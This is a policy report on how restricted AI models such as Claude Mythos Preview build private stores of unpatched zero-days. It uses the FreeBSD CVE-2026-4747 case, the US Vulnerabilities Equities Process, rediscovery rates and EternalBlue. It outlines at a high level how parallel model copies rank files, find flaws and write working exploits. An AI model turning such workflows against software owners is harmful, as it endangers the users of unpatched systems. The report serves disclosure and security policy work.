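# Concentrated vulnerability knowledge when only a few actors hold cyber-capable AI

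## Zero-day flaws and how a restricted AI model builds up a private store of them

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do things the software's owner does not allow, such as open a private file or take over a server. Nearly all sizable programs contain some. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about has no fix, and security researchers call it a zero-day. Finding zero-days in well-tested software used to take rare expertise and a lot of time. AI models have made it much faster and cheaper, and in 2026 the developers of the strongest models began to offer them only to approved users, a practice known as restricted access.

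Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, made this a practical matter. Anthropic did not train this general-purpose model specifically for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of severe zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and said the company planned no general release. About 50 organizations got access instead. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to also write complete exploits, meaning working code or methods that use a flaw to attack. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up in a field that was already improving fast. In Schneier on Security's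 *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie were less sure how far ahead it was, and pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models that anyone can use.

Restricting access to a cyber-capable AI model keeps it from many possible attackers, but it also leaves a few actors knowing more than everyone else about the weaknesses of software that everyone uses. A holder is an actor that knows of unfixed flaws the public does not know about. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends a lot on what a holder has and for how long.

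### One flaw, from 2008 to 2026

FreeBSD is a free operating system that runs mostly on servers. In November 2008 its developers added code that lets a file server check who is sending it requests. The code copied part of each incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. A sender could overwrite the neighboring memory by making the message too long. The flaw shipped with FreeBSD 8.0 and stayed in every version for the next 17 years.

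Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw in early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain one. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the most likely. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report if it is right. A final copy reads the reports and discards the trivial ones. For FreeBSD, this took several hours and covered hundreds of files, and nobody intervened after the first request.

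The model also wrote an exploit, which gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of an affected server. Many flaws never become usable attacks. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, the same team found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans the model could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. Writing an exploit can also help defenders. Someone who only read the FreeBSD code would have expected a standard protection to stop the attack, but the attempt to exploit the flaw showed that the protection did not apply there.

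Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, then reported the flaw privately to FreeBSD on 19 March 2026, and the project acknowledged the report the same day. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), sets the usual deadline at 90 days. In his message, which appears in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026), Carlini wrote that he had reproduced the whole attack on a fresh machine but was still only "like 99% sure", because a flaw this plain should not have lasted 17 years. From that day the flaw was no longer a zero-day in the strict sense, because its maker knew about it. But it was still unfixed, and it was now a secret held by both Anthropic and FreeBSD.

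A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. The FreeBSD developer markj (2026) wrote the patch for this flaw, in *rpcsec_gss*, on 24 March, and it amounts to one added check on the length of the message. That day FreeBSD also reserved the number CVE-2026-4747 for a CVE record, the standard public entry for a disclosed vulnerability. It released the patch and a public advisory on 26 March, and the record, MITRE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026), followed about two hours later. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install it. In this case, Carlini and his colleagues described the flaw and the attack at some length in a post on 7 April, twelve days after the patch was released, and the complete report followed on 2 June. The policy allows a shorter wait, for instance when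 the details are already public.

A patch protects only those who install it. FreeBSD (2026) told administrators in its advisory that there was no workaround. Each had to update the affected machine, and those who used the ready-made updates also had to schedule a restart. Until they did, their servers were exposed to an N-day, a flaw that is public and patched but still present on many machines. Carlini and colleagues think N-days may be more dangerous than zero-days in some ways, because attackers can learn from the patch where to look. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded.

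Organizations are slow to install patches. The median time to full patching rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, as cited by SecurityWeek (2026). Organizations fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. The same report attributes 31 percent of the incidents it covers to software flaws and 13 percent to stolen passwords, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

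### How a store forms

FreeBSD patched the flaw one week after it was reported. That was quick, partly because an expert had checked the flaw by hand and sent a suggested fix with the report. Patches would probably take longer if flaws arrived by the hundred.

A company can build up a store of secret flaws even if it intends to disclose every one it finds. Suppose its model finds 100 real flaws a week in shared software, its reviewers can check and report 40 a week, and the software's makers can together patch 15 a week. After ten weeks, the company has found 1,000 flaws and reported 400, and the makers have patched 150. The store then holds 850 unfixed flaws, of which 600 are known only to the company and 250 are also known to the makers concerned.

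If the company doubles its reviewers, it will have reported 800 flaws to the makers after ten weeks instead of 400. The makers will know about more of the flaws, but the store will still hold 850, because only patches shrink it. If the company stops searching at week ten, the makers will need another 57 weeks to patch what it has already found.

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) describes independent human review as the step that limits its rate of disclosure, and says that Anthropic and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report. Software makers are short of people too. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that some maintainers, the often unpaid developers who look after open-source projects, have asked Anthropic to slow down because a serious flaw takes about two weeks on average to patch. Anthropic's policy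 is to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. This is considerate and probably right, but it also keeps flaws secret for longer. Figures copied on 22 May in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) show that Anthropic had reported 1,499 more flaws than it knew had been patched. By 2 November the gap was 4,458.

Those numbers leave out flaws the company has not yet reported, which are harder to count. Anthropic's list of candidates is far longer, but *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw the model has produced, before anyone has checked it. Some will be false alarms or duplicates, so the list overstates the size of the store.

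A private store of flaws need not build up if software makers can fix them as fast as the model finds them. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release, according to the company's account in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Its team worked around the clock to do so. A maker with paid engineers who can set aside all other work can keep up, at least for a while. Other makers will struggle to, and the problem is worst for abandoned software, because no one will ever write patches for it.

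Keeping a flaw secret for one's own use is retention, and a set of retained flaws, with the exploits built on them, is a stockpile. The US government deliberately retains some flaws, which it chooses through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A company with a backlog of reports differs because it intends to disclose the flaws it holds, but that difference matters little if someone steals them. In April, Anthropic's researchers had exploits for unpatched flaws in every major web browser, and anyone who copied those files would have had the start of a stockpile. A company could also change its policy and begin retaining flaws, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a flaw is awaiting disclosure or somebody has decided to keep it.

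### What a holder has

A flaw that has already been found loses value once a patch exists, and loses more as people install the patch. It may also lose its secrecy through rediscovery, when another party finds it independently. VulnCheck, a security vendor, expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic reports them, and worries that attackers will too. Rediscovery by defenders shrinks the private store, but if attackers find the same flaws, each week of delay puts the people who run the software at greater risk.

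Unlike a stored flaw, the ability to find more on demand can't be patched away. The patch for CVE-2026-4747 closed one hole in FreeBSD but did not change the model that found it, and Anthropic was already reporting further FreeBSD flaws when it described this one. A new search is also cheap by the standards of the field. Carlini and colleagues ran their procedure a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, plus several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, though they note that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. An actor with this ability does not need to stockpile flaws, because it can choose a target and then look for flaws in whatever software the target uses.

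In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, argued that a government with such a model would "almost by definition" find flaws that no one else knows, and would want to use them quietly for spying. He was describing how valuable the ability would be, and offered no evidence there that any government had used it this way.

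Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks that AI could eventually run out of flaws to find. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he calls the defects finite and says defenders can at last find all of them. That may turn out to be true for one well-staffed program, but Firefox's own record is a reason for caution. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already scanned the browser, which led to 22 security fixes in version 148. Two versions later, findings from the stronger Mythos model led to 271 more. The scans may have differed in effort as well as in model, but a later model can evidently find many flaws that an earlier one missed. Developers also keep writing new code. The ability to find flaws remains an advantage until others get it too or there is little left to find, so patching any one flaw doesn't end that advantage.

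A holder can also influence whose software gets checked first, even if it keeps no flaws secret and attacks no one. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose which programs the model read and which companies could run it on their own code. Schneier and Lie, in their essay for Schneier on Security, think it was sensible to begin with the largest vendors of widely used software, but they object to a private company deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. They worry in particular about industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. A model trained mostly on popular code is probably weakest on these, and an attacker who knows the field could compensate for that weakness. Schneier and Lie would give access to outside specialists who know such systems. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* raises the related question of who decides whether,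 when and to whom to disclose a flaw if a private company controls the model that finds it. For open-source software, Anthropic had given a partial answer in April, when it invited maintainers to apply for access.

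## How the US government decides which flaws to keep secret

Since February 2010 the US government has had a written procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it for its own use. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision, and the VEP is meant to settle conflicts between agencies. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also protects government systems, may want to use a flaw to read an adversary's messages, while the Department of Homeland Security may want the same flaw fixed because American hospitals run the same software.

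The public knew little about how the government made these decisions until April 2014. That month, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed passwords and keys on a large share of the world's websites. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for years, which the government denied. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, then published a statement explaining the process. He wrote that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would leave Americans unprotected and would not serve national security, but he did not promise that the government would stop keeping flaws secret. He listed questions for agencies that proposed to keep a flaw secret, including whether they could use it briefly and then disclose it.

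The present rules date from November 2017, when the Trump administration published a charter for the process. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the charter came amid growing concern that the government was hoarding flaws, after it lost control of hacking tools that others then used in attacks around the world. In a blog post accompanying the charter, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret, arguing that they let the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

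### From discovery to decision

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) directs agencies to disclose any flaw they discover unless they can show an overriding interest in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The charter is executive policy, not a statute, so a president can change or drop it.

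A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" covers anything the government has learned of since 16 February 2010, when the original process took effect. A flaw counts as "publicly known" as soon as the software's maker is aware of it, even if nobody else is and no patch exists. For example, the FreeBSD flaw was outside the process once Carlini had reported it, though the patch was still a week away. Thousands of flaws that AI companies have reported but makers have not yet patched are also outside the process. If an agency learns of one, the charter does not require a review of what the agency does with it.

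The agency that finds a qualifying flaw must notify the VEP's executive secretariat as soon as practicable. It describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosure or secrecy, which the charter calls "restriction". The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies. Any agency that claims an equity has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation. Those that disagree then have seven business days to discuss it with the finder and the secretariat. If they cannot agree, they draw up options for the Equities Review Board.

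The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. Ten departments and offices have seats:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Central Intelligence Agency
- Defense, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command
- Justice, which includes the FBI
- Homeland Security
- State
- Treasury
- Commerce
- Energy

The White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, directs the process. The NSA, which perhaps has the strongest interest in keeping flaws secret, serves as the secretariat. It circulates the submissions, keeps the records and prepares the annual report. This role gives it no extra vote, but the other agencies depend on its paperwork.

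Board members weigh four groups of considerations. The defensive group, by far the longest, covers how widely people use the product, what an attacker needs in order to exploit the flaw, how much harm could follow, and how likely others are to find it. Members also consider whether adversaries would work backward from a patch to the flaw, and whether enough users would install the patch in time to make up for that. The second group concerns intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. It covers how valuable the flaw is, whether the agency has another way to get the same result, and whether disclosure would reveal its sources or methods. The third and fourth groups cover how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would be affected if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

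The charter assigns no weights to any of this. Two boards could answer every question identically and still decide differently.

The board tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, it votes, and a majority is enough for a preliminary decision. Any agency with a stake in the flaw may contest that decision, which sends the dispute up through the committees of the National Security Council. If no agency contests it, the decision becomes final. Members can also choose options that fall between full disclosure and full secrecy. They can issue advice that protects users without describing the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, limit how agencies may use the flaw, or inform the maker indirectly.

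When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it is to tell the maker within seven business days if possible, then follow up on whether the maker acts. When the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger. There is no deadline for ending the secrecy, so the board could renew it indefinitely.

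### Flaws that never reach the board

The charter excludes flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners, and flaws tied to sensitive operations, from the board's decision. For example, a company that sells the government a hacking method may insist on a nondisclosure agreement, or a foreign intelligence service may share a flaw on condition that the Americans keep it secret. The details of the exclusions are in a classified annex. The agency concerned lists excluded flaws internally and reports them to the board's chair. Other members learn only how many each agency has.

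In 2016, before the VEP charter, the FBI paid an outside party for a way into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. It then announced that it could not submit the flaw to the VEP because it had bought the use of the tool but not the technical details of how it worked. Apple's customers remained exposed to the flaw, and no board weighed their interest against the FBI's.

The partner exception is probably the charter's weakest point. An agency that finds a flaw itself has to submit it, but an agency that obtains one on restrictive terms may not have to. This rewards agencies for accepting such terms, and sellers have their own reasons to ask for them, since a patched flaw is worth much less. The charter also doesn't limit the exception to agreements signed before 2017. An agency that used an AI developer's model under a contract with confidentiality terms might be able to argue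 that the exception covers the findings. It is not publicly known whether any agency has done so.

Flaws found in open, unclassified research with federal funding also do not have to go through the board, but the researchers' agency must notify the secretariat.

### What the published figures leave out

In 2015 the NSA said on its website that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The agency said it had not disclosed the rest, either for national security reasons or because the products' makers had already fixed them.

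The NSA's 91 percent disclosure rate does not measure how quickly the agency disclosed flaws. Current and former officials told Reuters that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. A flaw disclosed after three years of use counts the same as one disclosed after a week. The rate also treats all flaws alike, though a single hole in Windows could be worth more to an intelligence agency, and more dangerous to the public, than ten in obscure programs. And it covers only flaws that went through the review, so any others are not counted.

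In 2019, Congress passed a law that requires annual reports on the process with an unclassified appendix. According to the appendix for fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time that year, and the government had earlier decided to keep the other ten secret, so the yearly review does sometimes reverse a decision. But the appendix had no figure for flaws retained, so readers can't use it to work out what share of flaws the government disclosed.

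### Why rediscovery decides the matter

Keeping a flaw secret gives the government a way to spy, and it does the public almost no harm if nobody else ever finds or steals the flaw. But if a hostile service already has it, secrecy leaves Americans exposed to that service when a patch would protect them. Most of the argument over keeping flaws secret is about which of these cases is more common. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stockpile.

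Two studies tried to measure this in 2017. One was *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* by Ablon and Bogart (2017), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They obtained records of more than 200 exploits and the flaws behind them, dating from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private research group they called Busby. In slides under the same title, Ablon (2017) describes the group as a stand-in for a nation state.

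They picked a length of time, say a year, and divided the 14 years into intervals of that length. At the end of each interval, they calculated the percentage of flaws then in the stockpile that others had found and made public. They removed those flaws, added the group's new finds and repeated the calculation for the next interval. The rediscovery rate was the median of these percentages, which was 0.87 percent for 90 days and 5.7 percent for a year. When they treated all 14 years as one interval, it was 40 percent.

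The second study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), came from Harvard and used public records of flaws reported to software makers. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when more than one party had reported it independently. The July version covered over 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, according to Naked Security. It put rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent within a year, about three times RAND's figure. A revision in October used a smaller set of about 2,600 flaws, and the overall rate fell to 12.7 percent, with 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. People usually quote the July figures, but the October ones are presumably better.

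Small differences in a yearly rate add up. If others learn of a share *r* of a stockpile's flaws each year, and the risk stays constant, they know 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ of the flaws after *n* years. At 5.7 percent a year, 94.3 percent of the flaws are still known only to the holder after one year. After five years, that falls to 0.943⁵, or about 75 percent, and others know about 25 percent.

| Rediscovery per year | Known to others after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
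|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | 16% | 25% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, October) | 12.7% | 33% | 49% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, July, low end) | 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, July, high end) | 20% | 49% | 67% |

At the RAND rate, a holder could reasonably expect most of its five-year-old flaws to still be secret, but at 15 percent it should assume that someone else knows any given one. Trey Herr argued in CyberScoop that with rediscovery rates this high, agencies should retain fewer flaws or examine each one more closely.

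The constant risk is a simplification that the data from both studies contradict. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. If most duplicates come early, a flaw that survives its first months is safer than the formula assumes, and the 56 percent is too high. RAND's data instead suggest that 5.7 percent a year understates losses. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter of Busby's exploits did not last 18 months, because someone patched the flaw or a software upgrade made the exploit obsolete. On the exponential curve that Ablon used to calculate the average life expectancy of 6.9 years, about half of the exploits would have stopped working after five years, compared with about a quarter at 5.7 percent a year. The two calculations measure somewhat different things, since an exploit can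 stop working without anyone having rediscovered the flaw. But a holder who plans on losing 5.7 percent a year will probably lose more.

Neither study measured how much rival governments' stockpiles overlap, which is what the board most needs to know. RAND compared one private collection with public knowledge, and Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections with each other would have been ideal. If Russian or Chinese services had found half of Busby's flaws and kept quiet, RAND would still have counted those flaws as secret. The Harvard figures come from people who report what they find, often for a reward, and who tend to examine the same popular products with similar tools, so they may duplicate each other's work more than spies do. The true overlap could be well above both estimates or below them.

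In the July version of their paper, Herr and colleagues tried to estimate the harm. They combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA had in use, and concluded that flaws the US kept secret and others rediscovered might account for up to a third of all zero-days that defenders catch in use each year. This figure is an upper bound and depends on an estimate of a classified number, so it is more a reason for concern than support for any particular policy.

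A low risk for each flaw can add up to a high risk for a whole stockpile. At RAND's rate of 0.87 percent in 90 days, the chance that others find and publish at least one of 100 retained flaws in that time is 58 percent, if the flaws are independent. Anyone defending retention will cite the small risk for each flaw, but someone who runs a hospital network may care more about whether an attacker has any of the hundred.

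Ablon draws arguments for both secrecy and disclosure from her results. In favor of secrecy, long lives and few collisions suggest that software has a great many flaws, so fixing one protects people only a little. They also suggest that flaws are hard to find, so others probably won't find the same ones. In favor of disclosure, the collision rate is not zero, and for a serious enough flaw, any chance that someone else will find it may be too much. Even critics of the government's secrecy generally did not want it to disclose everything. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, accepted that a modern intelligence service must keep access to some flaws.

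### What AI changes

All of these rates describe software that people searched by hand or with older tools. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin describes AI as a move from sparse to dense discovery. Denser discovery makes a retained flaw far harder to keep exclusive. For example, if two teams independently search a program with 1,000 flaws and each finds 20 at random, a flaw found by one team has a 2 percent chance of also being found by the other. If each finds 600, the chance is 60 percent. Teams that use the same model will probably overlap more, because they'll tend to miss the same flaws.

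The flaws most at risk are the old ones that holders keep for long-term use. A quarter of Busby's exploits lasted more than nine and a half years, and the flaws Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD and OpenBSD were even older. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief predicts that intelligence agencies will lose sources as companies find and patch the flaws that their exploits depend on. Its author also asserts that some of the flaws Mythos found were exploits that governments had built over decades. He gives no evidence for this, and it would be hard to get, since an agency that lost an exploit this way would have good reason not to disclose it. The prediction doesn't depend on this claim, because if defenders find a large share of all existing flaws, they will find some that agencies have kept secret.

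Agencies can replace the flaws they lose if they have a model of the same kind, and a Cipher Brief article predicts that every serious service will try. In RAND's data, the median time to write a working exploit for a flaw already found was 22 days. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites a report by Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. The comparison is loose, because Busby worked on secret flaws and the model started from public ones. It still suggests that a government with a strong model can build a new stockpile as it loses the old one, an advantage that governments without such a model lack.

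AI therefore strengthens the case for disclosure on two of the VEP charter's criteria, the likelihood of discovery and the existence of alternatives, because others will soon find the flaw anyway and the agency can get another. Rob Joyce, now out of government, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that adversaries would have the same capability in perhaps six to eighteen months, and certainly no later. If he is right, a board that retained a flaw in April 2026 should have assumed that rivals could find it by October 2027, after at most one yearly review. His forecast is one informed person's judgment, but even if he is off by a year, that is much shorter than the 6.9 years that RAND found the average exploit lasts.

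The criteria about patches, by contrast, favor keeping a flaw secret. Attackers can learn from a patch and many users install it late, so disclosure could increase the danger at first, especially for old industrial and medical equipment that may never receive the patch. This is a poor reason to keep the flaw secret, though a good one to plan the patch's release carefully, because rivals who find the flaw on their own will not wait for a patch before using it.

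The board would also have far more to do. It meets once a month, and in fiscal year 2023 its work led to 39 disclosures. If one agency's model confirmed 100 flaws a week, the board would face more than 400 new cases at every meeting. Members could not weigh four groups of considerations for each. They would have to decide by category, perhaps with automatic disclosure for everything except a short list of targets, or let cases pile up, which would keep those flaws secret until the board decided.

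A deeper problem is that the charter covers the flaws the government knows about, not its ability to find them. An agency with a strong model can wait until it has a target, find a flaw, submit it for review, and argue for keeping it secret for a few weeks, much as Daniel's 2014 list allowed. Its stockpile would be small at every yearly review, and it could comply fully with the charter while still using secret flaws to attack whenever it wished.

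In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the United States must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations because AI will find so many more of them. They recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to know. Their argument carries weight because Daniel ran the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) and previously defended it in public. The security company Rapid7 also wants the government to update the VEP. Melissa Hathaway, whose article Schneier (2026) shared in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, puts more stress on repair and wants governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure and patching nationally and internationally.

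### An AI company under the same test

Unlike the NSA, an AI company that finds flaws has no intelligence mission. It gains little from keeping a flaw secret, and a theft from its files could ruin its reputation. The rules reflect this difference. Anthropic's policy normally gives a software maker 90 days before publication, whereas the VEP lets the board renew a decision to keep a flaw secret every year without limit. Anthropic also publishes more information, with a public dashboard that updates the counts of reported and patched flaws as they change, while the government's appendix gives a total once a year.

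But Anthropic wrote that policy and can change it. No outside body has a vote on which flaws the company reports first or how long it holds one back. The VEP includes Commerce and Homeland Security as well as the intelligence agencies, and an agency that loses a vote can appeal. A company's security team may argue just as hard, but everyone involved works for the same chief executive. That could affect the decision if a flaw were in the product of a large customer or a competitor, or if a government that buys the company's services asked it to delay.

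Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is explicitly voluntary, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) criticized it for leaving open how machine-found flaws would reach defenders. The government has since set up a clearinghouse under the order to coordinate reports and patches, but Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes AI developers' participation as voluntary too.

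The VEP does not cover these companies either, except for flaws they report to the government. Suppose a company's model finds a serious flaw. If the company tells the software's maker on Monday and a federal agency on Tuesday, the flaw is already "publicly known" under the charter, and the agency has nothing to submit. If it tells the agency first, the flaw qualifies for review, unless an agreement between the two exempts it and so lets the agency keep it secret without a vote of the board.

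## EternalBlue, a withheld flaw that was stolen

For more than five years, the NSA broke into Windows computers with an exploit called EternalBlue. It used a flaw in the service that lets Windows machines share files over a network. An attacker who sent that service specially made messages could run code on the machine without its user clicking on anything. The NSA kept the flaw secret until thieves stole the exploit, and in 2017 others used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

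Former NSA employees described the years when the agency kept the flaw secret in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post report. One called the intelligence gathered with EternalBlue "unreal", and another compared using the exploit to fishing with dynamite. At first it crashed so many machines that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, after the Windows error screen, and the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee recalled the fear that a target would notice the exploit and use it against the United States, where it could have left the whole Defense Department open to attack.

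### From the theft to the attacks

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. The first tools attacked network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet, according to Fortune (2016). Officials leading the investigation soon discounted the popular theories that a leaker like Edward Snowden had taken the tools or that Russia had hacked into NSA headquarters. Former officials later told the Post that the tools were identical to ones a former contractor, Harold Martin, was accused of taking, but it was unclear how the Shadow Brokers had obtained them.

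After the first release, the Obama administration decided that the exposed tools had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should alert the makers of the affected products. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about EternalBlue too, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April (CERT-EU, 2019), the Shadow Brokers published a large final collection that included EternalBlue. These were finished exploits that even a novice could use, whereas a description of the flaw would have taken time and skill to turn into an attack.

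WannaCry struck four weeks later, on 12 May. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Its creators had combined EternalBlue with code that made it spread from machine to machine by itself, which the NSA had never intended. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, reported more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries, while Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries. That first evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking any more devices.

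The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, though it did not target the NHS specifically. It locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption without being infected, in some cases because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. Emergency departments at five hospitals had to send patients elsewhere. The NHS identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000.

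NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), published on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, describes how Russian military intelligence built NotPetya to paralyze Ukrainian organizations and planted it in tax software that Ukrainian businesses had to use. The malware then spread through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk came to a halt, causing chaos at ports worldwide, and the drugmaker Merck could not supply vaccines. The British and American governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018.

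### What the attacks cost

Nobody has a precise total for either attack. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each in the billions of dollars. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million. About £19 million of this was lost patient care, assuming the attack disrupted 1 percent of care for a week. The other £73 million was for IT support, nearly all of it after the attack. The department called the estimate approximate because no one had systematically collected cost data at the time.

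The Federal Reserve economists give an estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya. The security company Cybereason had earlier added up the losses that companies reported and reached $1.2 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which thought the real cost was probably much higher. Such a sum would miss many small firms in Ukraine, where the security company ESET placed 80 percent of the damage, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). It would also miss many losses further along the supply chain. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found in *Pirates without borders* that the attack spread from the companies it hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold.

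The stolen exploit caused only part of NotPetya's damage. The malware also stole login credentials and used them to move between machines. Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, says this caused most of the harm, though he had reason to play down the exploit's role. A patch for EternalBlue could not stop an attacker who already had a valid password, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones on the same network.

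### Why the patch did not prevent the damage

Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry struck and 105 days before NotPetya did. By the time NotPetya struck in June, the need to install the patch was widely known because of WannaCry.

In England, the central body responsible for NHS technology had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organizations to patch. But the health department had no formal way to check whether they had, and the technology body could not order a hospital to act. Before the attack, the technology body had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. According to the National Audit Office, every infected organization had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a free patch was available. Better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even the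 unpatched machines.

Some of this was neglect, but patching can be hard. Many organizations run customized software that an update might break, and a hospital can't easily take its systems offline to test one. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA and Microsoft had done their part, but that no senior official had told the world how serious this flaw was. A stronger warning might have helped, though it would also have pointed attackers to the flaw.

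Organizations still patch too slowly to make a repeat unlikely. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue 31 days after the patch was released. At the 43-day median patching time that Verizon reported for 2025, more than half of organizations would still have been exposed.

### Another group already had some of the tools

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it calls Buckeye had been using versions of NSA tools since at least 31 March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 leak. Researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. The first known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

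Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a group linked to China used its own exploit, which relied on two Windows zero-days, to install a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool that gives an attacker lasting access to a machine. It does not report that the group had EternalBlue itself. Two other exploits in the Shadow Brokers' collection relied on one of the same zero-days. Microsoft patched that one in March 2017, so the group had been able to use it for almost a year while the NSA kept it secret.

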